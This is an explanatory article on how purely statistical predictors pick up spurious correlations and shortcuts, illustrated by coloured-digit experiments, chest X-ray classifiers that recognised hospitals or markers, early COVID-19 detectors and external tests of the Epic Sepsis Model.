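# How predictors without explanatory models cope with spurious correlation, bias and manipulation

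## What a purely statistical predictor is and how it can go wrong

A purely statistical predictor is a model that reproduces the relation between inputs and outcomes in a set of data but includes no stated explanation of how the outcomes come about. For example, shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely than others to buy dental floss, so a supermarket's recommendation software can offer floss to anyone with toothpaste in the basket without any information about teeth. Spam filters, many credit scores and most neural networks (formulas with very many adjustable numbers, which software tunes on examples) are also purely statistical predictors.

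An explanatory model represents how the outcome comes about, through causes, physical equations or rules. Heating a litre of water from 20 to 100 degrees Celsius takes about 335 kilojoules, so a kettle that delivers 2 kilowatts needs a little under three minutes. The same equation also covers cases nobody has timed, such as twice the water, which takes twice as long. A predictor fitted to a log of one family's kettle might predict that kettle's times just as well, but it would have little basis for predicting the times of a different kettle. Explanatory models do not always predict better, though. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, criticises the assumption, common in many disciplines, that a model with high explanatory power must also have high predictive power.

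In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) classifies models by which of three levels of question they can answer. Association concerns what one observation implies about another, such as what buying toothpaste implies about buying floss. It is written P(y|x), the probability of y given that we see x. Intervention concerns what happens if somebody acts, for instance if the shop doubles its price. It is written P(y|do(x)), the probability of y if we set x. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened had things gone otherwise. Pearl argues that passive observation alone cannot answer the price question, however much sales data there is, because customers react to the new price and earlier price rises may have happened in different circumstances. An experiment can answer it, and so can observation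 combined with the right assumptions about causes.

In practice the two kinds of model differ in degree, because statistical predictors contain knowledge from several sources, including their architecture. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have relied on position in this way, so its design already contains an assumption about pictures.

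The choice of inputs can bring in a lot more knowledge of the subject. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) describes a project to predict whether a compound contains chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments into which its molecules break. The researchers first studied the hallmarks of chlorine and turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A decision tree built on those questions reached 95% accuracy on compounds with and without chlorine. The algorithm was statistical, but the questions contained much of the chemistry. Simulated training data can also bring in knowledge, since a robot controller that practises in a simulator picks up whatever physics the programmers wrote into the simulator. Explanatory models, in turn, usually contain numbers fitted to measurements.

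"Explainable AI" tools describe the predictor, so they differ from an explanatory model, which describes what is being predicted. A typical tool produces a heatmap, an image that highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses heatmaps as a way to catch models that score well for the wrong reasons. For example, a heatmap may show that a classifier relied on the grass behind a cow, but it doesn't explain anything about cows.

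### The dispute over prediction and explanation

Statisticians were arguing about whether prediction needs an explanatory model well before neural networks became common. Breiman divided his profession into two cultures. One assumes a particular random process behind the data and estimates its parameters, while the other treats the process as unknown and judges an algorithm by its accuracy on new cases. His best argument is that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, which may not be nature's. Two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, pass the usual checks and reach different conclusions about how the data arose, whereas a prediction can be checked against new cases. Anderson (2008), in *The End of Theory*, an essay for the magazine Wired, went much further, declaring that "Correlation is enough." His best evidence was Google, which ranked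 pages, matched advertisements and translated languages without a theory of any of them. Pearl (2020), replying to Breiman in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, accepts that an uninterpretable algorithm can safely do the predicting once a causal model has settled what to estimate, but argues that accurate prediction alone gives no guidance for policies and interventions. Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, adds the example of COVID-19, when early data were too sparse and unreliable to act on without prior models of how epidemics spread. Theory did not end, and *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) reports that the revolution in econometrics, and in parts of public health and political science, was instead the spread of methods for causal inference.

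### Why minimising average error picks up spurious correlations

Most statistical predictors come out of a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. Given n examples, each with an input x and a known outcome y, training looks for the function f with the smallest average error:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty for each mistake. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

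Nothing in the formula represents why x and y go together. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the consequence with photographs of cows, mostly on green pasture, and camels, mostly in deserts. Suppose 900 of 1,000 photographs show the animal in its usual landscape. The rule "green means cow, beige means camel" is wrong on the other 100, for an average loss of 0.10. If the best body-shape rule found so far in training is wrong on 150, its average loss is 0.15, so minimising the loss favours the landscape rule. That rule then fails on a cow at the beach. Such a correlation is spurious because it helps in the training data but does not hold when circumstances change. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a model may predict accurately because it has found a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody can explain,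 or an accident of its training data. The average loss can be identical in all three cases.

Arjovsky and colleagues also give an example small enough to solve by hand. A cause X₁ influences the outcome Y, and Y in turn influences a third quantity X₂:

- X₁ = random, with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

A model might predict severity of illness from exposure to a virus (X₁) and a fever reading (X₂). X₁ is a causal feature because it influences the outcome, while X₂ is anti-causal because the outcome influences it. With σ² = 10, the rule that minimises squared error is roughly 0.09·X₁ + 0.91·X₂, so nearly all the weight falls on the fever reading. With σ² = 20, the weights shift to about 0.05 and 0.95. If a broken thermometer always reads 1,000,000, the first rule's prediction jumps to about 910,000, while the causal rule, "predict X₁", is unaffected.

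As long as nobody touches the thermometer, the causal rule has a mean squared error of 10, compared with about 0.9 for the two-feature rule, so this example does not show that predictors should always use only causes. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, states a general theorem that a predictor using unstable features does worse than a causal one in its worst environment. The theorem does not establish how often real environments change enough to matter, and where they change little, the fever reading still predicts better.

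Spurious correlations get into data in several ways. Confounding means that an unrecorded cause affects two or more of the recorded quantities. Yellowed fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, and scrubbing the fingers does nothing for the lungs. If the data do record smoking, call it z, an analyst can correct for it:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

The formula compares people with and without yellow fingers among smokers, does the same among non-smokers, and averages the results, weighted by the size of each group. It is correct only if smoking is the only common cause. Pearl acknowledges that the data can neither confirm nor refute this assumption in a three-variable case like this one, so the answer depends entirely on it.

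Selection causes the cows-and-camels problem because the pictures that reached the dataset are not a fair sample of cows. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) names sampling noise as another source of spurious correlation. An irrelevant yes-or-no feature matches ten labels with probability 1/1,024, so a dataset with ten examples and a thousand such features will contain, on average, about one that matches every label by chance.

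The way people collect data can also introduce spurious correlations. If a clinic records its patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another, the hum of the room predicts the diagnosis. Researchers call reliance on such cues the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, finds that systematic audits of such collections for this effect remain rare. The same problem occurs in animal experiments. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint.

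More data reduces spurious correlations caused by sampling noise, but not those with other causes. A million photographs from the same pastures still contain the same grass. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that relies on such a correlation, scoring well on the usual test but failing elsewhere. They find that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

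### Why networks often settle on the simpler cue

When two cues both predict the label, there is good evidence that neural networks often learn to rely on the simpler one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with composite images. Each had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a photograph of a car or a truck in the other. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. After training, the researchers shuffled one half at a time across the images. Shuffling the digits, the simpler cue, reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made essentially no difference, which showed that the networks had ignored the vehicles.

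Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one dataset, a single straight cut could reach at most 95% accuracy, while features that needed several pieces allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the straight cut. This simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data, although researchers had mostly cited it as the reason networks generalise well. The datasets were artificial, and Shah and colleagues offer the wider conclusion as a conjecture. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

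A predictor can come to rely on a simple cue partly because the usual loss for classification is already small once that cue gets the examples right, which leaves little pressure to learn anything further.

Simplicity does not explain every case. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) built tasks in which a straight boundary on the reliable feature predicts the label perfectly, while the spurious feature is only partly predictive. Classifiers still relied on the spurious feature. The paper attributes this to two properties of the data. The first is geometric. Classifying every animal by shape takes larger weights than using the background for typical pictures and shape for the exceptions. The second is statistical. When typical pictures far outnumber exceptions, training puts weight on the background early and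 takes very long to remove it.

### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built a task with known correlations to test invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to find rules that hold equally well across several sources of data. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time in both the training and test data. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, about 85% overall, but only 10% of the time in the test set.

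A rule that follows shape therefore scores 75% everywhere, while one that follows colour scores 85% in training. Combining the two cues gives no better training accuracy than colour alone. Suppose shape points to label 1 and colour to label 0. In the pooled training data, label 0 then has a weight of 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 and label 1 has 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, so label 0 is nearly twice as likely. The best guess follows colour whenever the cues disagree, so the most accurate rule on data like the training data ignores shape altogether.

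| Rule | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow shape (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Follow colour (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Network trained on coloured digits | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |

The trained network's scores were close to those of the colour rule. The extra points in training presumably come from memorised examples. The 17.1% in the test is far below what random guessing would score, but it suggests that the network made some use of shape.

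The network worked as the formula specifies. If the test digits had followed the training pattern, the colour rule would have been ten percentage points more accurate than the shape rule. The only warning sign was that colour's reliability differed between the two training sets, at 80% in one and 90% in the other, while shape's stayed at 75%. The standard practice of pooling and shuffling the data removes this difference.

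### Three kinds of failure, and how to test for them

Colour in this example is an accidental pattern, which holds in the training data but not elsewhere. Predictors can also fail because the sample differs systematically from the population it stands for (dataset bias), or because the recorded outcome is a stand-in for the one that matters (a proxy label). Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool that Amazon developed from past human decisions. It favoured men, and removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from details such as the name of a women's college. A model like that has learned its data correctly, and more data of the same kind would only make it reproduce the past decisions more closely.

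Deliberate manipulation is a separate problem because someone is looking for the model's mistakes. They may alter an input, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong (an adversarial example), or plant material in the training data to change how the trained model behaves (data poisoning). People may also change their own behaviour to get a better score. Because the manipulator chooses the cases, a low average error on past cases offers little protection.

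A common measure of how well a predictor does, especially in medicine, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the model gives a random patient who has the condition a higher score than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three sick patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the model ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. The measure depends only on ranking and does not reflect how rare the condition is. A model with an AUROC of about 0.88 can catch 80% of the sick and wrongly flag 20% of the healthy. If one person in a hundred has the condition, that makes about 25 false alarms for every true one.

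The source of the test cases matters at least as much as the measure. Researchers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and test the model on it, which gives in-domain accuracy. For the stars and moons, such a test cannot distinguish a rule about shape from a rule about position, because both give the right answer on every picture. Out-of-domain testing uses data from a different setting, such as another hospital or a later year, or data that researchers have altered on purpose, as with the recoloured digits. The difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called distribution shift. An easier check is to hide the relevant part of the input and see whether the model still does well. Geirhos and colleagues mention models that answered questions about a film without being given it.

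A model's accuracy can drop out of domain even if it did not rely on a shortcut, because the new hospital may have harder cases or its doctors may apply the diagnosis differently. A model that does rely on a shortcut can still score well out of domain if the shortcut also works in the new setting. And if every hospital records the same faulty target, a model can pass the test at all of them.

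## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

In 2018 it was unclear whether a neural network that read X-rays well at one hospital would do so at another. To find out, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai data, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. Its labels were also more inclusive, because the labelling software counted pneumonia as present if a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

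The researchers trained a convolutional network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, then tested each version on patients it had not seen. The table gives the AUROC in each test.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

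Networks trained on X-rays from either NIH or Mount Sinai did worse on X-rays from the other hospital. A network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. AUROC is based on pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and in most of the pooled test's pairs the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A network can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

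A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which differed between hospitals. But the token wasn't necessary. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanners, image processing or file compression could leave such traces.

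### How a hospital marker becomes a predictor

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 10,000 X-rays and print their own marker in the corner of each one. Pneumonia affects 9% of patients at A and 1% at B. At both hospitals, a shadow on the lung appears in half of the patients with pneumonia and a tenth of those without it.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 900 | 100 |
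| Shadow and pneumonia | 450 | 50 |
| Shadow but no pneumonia | 910 | 990 |
| Chance of pneumonia given a shadow | 33.1% | 4.8% |
| Chance of pneumonia given clear lungs | 5.2% | 0.6% |

A network that minimises its average error on these 20,000 images will use both the marker and the shadow, because together they give the most accurate probabilities. It will then score a patient with clear lungs at A slightly higher (5.2%) than a patient with a shadow at B (4.8%).

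On the pooled data, the shadow alone gives an AUROC of 0.70, the marker alone 0.71 and the two combined 0.81. Within either hospital, the combined rule scores 0.70 because every patient there has the same marker, so the higher pooled score doesn't help a doctor at hospital A. At a third hospital that used each marker on half its X-rays, regardless of disease, the combined rule would score 0.60, less than the shadow alone.

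Zech and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real images. They drew five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but each hospital's share of the cases varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
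| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the pooled test. In Indiana, the network trained with equal disease rates did best, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each of its figures could be off by nearly 0.1 in either direction. The experiment is good evidence that unequal disease rates caused the inflated internal scores, because the researchers changed the rates and kept the hospitals the same.

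The same problem can arise inside one hospital. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

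### COVID-19 detectors with a separate source for each answer

NIH and Mount Sinai each had patients with and without pneumonia, but many early COVID-19 detectors learned from data in which all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. Anything that identified the source therefore also predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021). They used 408 positive X-rays from an online collection of images from scientific papers and websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH collection.

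DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset in which positive and negative images both came from the region of Valencia in Spain, then trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on the other. The classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new images from their training sources, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Guessing scores 0.5, so they lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. The drop occurred even when all the training images came from a single region.

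The researchers checked two other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models did no better on outside data, so the network's size did not explain it. Another possibility was that X-rays in scientific papers may show unusually clear signs of disease, but the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

The researchers first made heatmaps to see which parts of the image mattered. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. Next they trained a pair of image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also added and removed markers and altered the borders. So the datasets contained both real signs and shortcuts.

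DeGrave and colleagues edited images directly to test whether a marker changes the diagnosis, which neither method can prove. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the detector's estimated probability for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images. The estimated odds rose several hundredfold, though the probability stayed below 1%. These individual examples show that the detectors used the cues, but not how much of their overall accuracy depended on them.

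DeGrave and colleagues go further and conclude that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They note that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so shortcuts based on these would also work on outside data. This part of the argument is weaker, because a network that can detect sex may not use it to diagnose COVID-19.

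### Cues that work at many hospitals

Testing a classifier at other hospitals does not expose every shortcut, because some come from medical practice rather than from one hospital's equipment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and the drain is easier to see than the collapse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. Patients who arrive at an emergency department with an undiagnosed collapse have no drain yet, so the lower figure better indicates how the classifier would perform there.

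A network may also infer what kind of patient an X-ray comes from and use that to predict the label. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) found that notes from a patient's earlier hospital stays are often enough to predict the labels on a later X-ray without the image. Earlier work had recovered scanner type and patient demographics from X-rays, so a good score may partly reflect risks that the doctor already knows about.

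A network can identify which collection a chest X-ray came from even after researchers remove the obvious cues. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 images from each of four public collections and gave them the same file format and size. They cropped the images to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where markers usually are. A network still identified the right collection about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did almost as well when the researchers left only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels, and it reached 89% with only the outlines of organs and bones. The outlines may reflect differences between patients as well as equipment, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

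Newer architectures do not avoid the problem either. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined attention heads, the components of a transformer that set how much weight each part of the input gets. In one network, a single head concentrated on corner annotations in 62% of 200 COVID-19 images and 79% of 200 NIH images. Two related networks had heads that did the same in 80% and 88% of the COVID-19 images. Attention to a marker doesn't by itself show that the marker changed the diagnosis. Establishing that would take an edit like the marker swap.

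### Looking for shortcuts before use

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, developed software to make such edits in large numbers. It adds signs of a chosen disease to a real X-ray and is designed to leave everything else unchanged. Two radiologists rated 800 edited images and found 93% realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, the requested finding appeared in 89 to 99% of cases.

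The researchers then gave edited versions of normal X-rays to four existing models. Adding one disease also changed the scores for others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the score for a hernia. The models seemed to treat any sign of illness as evidence for every illness. But the editing was imperfect. An enlarged heart appeared in 35 to 50% of images edited to show some other disease, and even more often in those edited to show fluid in the lungs, so some of the higher scores for enlarged hearts were correct.

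Training on edited images alongside real ones raised AUROC by 3 to 19% on images from NIH and from the Boston hospital whose X-rays had trained the image generator. At outside hospitals, AUROC rose by 1 to 11% for five of the six diseases, but models trained on much larger collections still did better. The training also made the model tend to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, because each edited image had only one added disease.

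An audit can also examine the data before anyone trains a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, scores each recorded attribute on two measures. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability is how well software can infer the attribute from the image or other input. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. In 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, the riskiest attributes were the year of collection and the original height and width of the picture, probably because they indicate the camera or clinic. These attributes remained detectable after the researchers resized every picture to the same dimensions. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had a utility of zero. The estimated worst-case loss from relying on one of the riskiest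 attributes was about 0.2 AUROC.

This audit covers only recorded attributes. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, gives the example of rulers, which appear more often in pictures from cancer clinics. The audit could not test for rulers unless the data listed which pictures contained one. It would have missed Mount Sinai's reversed colours for the same reason.

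### How far pooling, local tests and special training help

There is some evidence that developers can reduce the problem. In the first experiment by Zech and colleagues, the network trained on both hospitals scored highest in Indiana, at 0.815 compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on one hospital, although the margins of error overlap. Pooling the data may have helped at a new hospital even while it inflated the internal score. Equalising disease rates between the hospitals in the training data closed the gap between internal and outside results.

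Careful data collection also matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that simply adding more images may not help.

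Local validation, which means testing a model on a hospital's own patients before use, is valuable because a model's performance at a new hospital is hard to predict, and an average over hospitals would hide large differences between them. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public collections and tested them on all four. On new images from the training collection, AUROC ranged from 0.742 to 0.944. On the other collections it ranged from 0.475, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.895. One network trained at Stanford did better on Spanish images (0.880) than on Stanford's own (0.816).

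Shortcuts probably do not account for all the drop, because the labels are also unreliable. In one case, labelling software recorded pneumonia for a report that explicitly said there was no sign of it. Hospitals can also use a local test to correct the cut-off above which a model flags a patient. When Rafferty and Rajan kept the original cut-offs, most models caught nearly all the sick patients at other hospitals but wrongly flagged very many healthy ones. However, adjusting the cut-off does not improve how well a model ranks patients, and a local test will not reveal a shortcut that works locally, such as relying on the difference between Mount Sinai's departments.

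Domain-generalisation training is meant to make a model work in settings it has not seen, for instance by penalising features that reveal the hospital. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026) tested this on a small scale. They first trained a network on unlabelled images from NIH and Stanford, then trained a pneumonia classifier on NIH labels. The unlabelled training raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 on a third collection, from a Radiological Society of North America challenge. The challenge organisers took those images from the NIH collection and had radiologists relabel them, so although the paper treats the collection as an unseen hospital, the gain is weak evidence that the method works at new hospitals.

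With the penalty, a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the network's features 85% of the time, down from 99% but still far above the 50% expected from guessing. AUROC on the third collection varied widely over three runs with the penalty and averaged 0.72, lower than without it. The lower average may be because features that reveal the hospital also carry information about disease. DeGrave and colleagues note that this kind of training cannot be used when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, because hiding the source would also hide the diagnosis.

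### Research models and products in use

Most of this evidence comes from research models trained on a few public datasets, so it does not establish how often approved products rely on hospital markers. Manufacturers may have more varied data and may test at more sites, but an approved product could still rely on a shortcut that also worked in the approval tests.

Studies of systems in use often don't measure reliance on shortcuts. In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), five radiologists in Thailand used a chest X-ray system for more than two months. Their readings agreed with its output in 93.6% of 19,871 cases, counting cases where a radiologist added a finding the system had missed. A classifier that relied on chest drains could also agree with radiologists most of the time, because patients with drains usually do have the disease. A check more relevant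 to shortcuts had the radiologists compare the system's heatmaps with the actual lesions in 4,549 cases. They rejected only about 5% for missing the lesions entirely, so the system probably didn't usually depend on corner markers alone, though a marker could still have raised or lowered its scores.

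## The Epic Sepsis Model in American hospitals

Researchers have checked one widely used product, the Epic Sepsis Model, for a shortcut. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. According to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), sepsis affects 1.7 million American adults a year. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many milder illnesses.

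Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of American patients, released the first version of the model in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic fitted the weights to 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations, using a penalty to keep the weights small. The software recalculates every patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes and can alert staff when a score reaches a threshold. Each hospital picks the threshold, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8.

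Hundreds of hospitals installed the model before outsiders had tested it properly. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers wrote that "no independent validations" had yet appeared, as quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

### The 2021 test and Epic's reply

The Michigan team, which included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's information sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. With the threshold at 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The 843 cases it caught made up only about one in eight of the flagged hospitalisations.

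Doctors often didn't need the alert to treat sepsis in time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics. The alerts were most useful for patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics. The model flagged 183 such patients, or one for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged.

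Epic disputed the conclusions. In its statement to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, the company described the 183 patients as people doctors might otherwise have missed, and said the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital needs to do before using the model. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also argued the threshold was too low for ordinary ward staff. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC.

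The disagreement over what counts as sepsis is more substantial. Singh said that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, although hospitals bill differently, and had set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. The billing code was therefore a proxy label for the illness. The Michigan team instead used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Epic replied in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, that sepsis has no single accepted definition and that the current international one, Sepsis-3, did not exist when it developed the first model. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own definition. But a model fitted to that definition learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, so it is of little help with the patients they overlook.

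Later tests mostly gave results close to the Michigan figure. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the first version and got an AUROC of 0.65. Two of the three used Michigan hospitalisations from overlapping dates, so they are not fully independent. The third covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

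### Scores before and after the doctor acts

A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a measurement of lactate, which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the model did before any such order. It used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

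The researchers took the highest score in each hospitalisation up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. For a score threshold of 6, the table also shows the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged and the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
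| Before the criteria and before any order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row has little practical meaning because it includes scores from after the patient developed sepsis. The last row is closest to the situation in which an alert would help, and there the model did no better than guessing. When the researchers applied the cut-off to one type of order at a time, blood cultures made the most difference (0.53) and fluids the least (0.61).

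Kamran and colleagues infer that the model relied partly on doctors' suspicions. Antibiotic orders were among its inputs, so a doctor who prescribed antibiotics to a patient who looked ill could raise that patient's score. Suppose doctors order a blood culture for 40 of the 50 patients on a ward who will develop sepsis, and for 95 of the 950 who will not. A model that checks only for the order has an AUROC of 0.85 after the orders are placed, but 0.5 before then, when every patient has the same score.

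This shortcut comes from medical practice, like the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, so it can work at every hospital. But it doesn't help a doctor who does not yet suspect sepsis.

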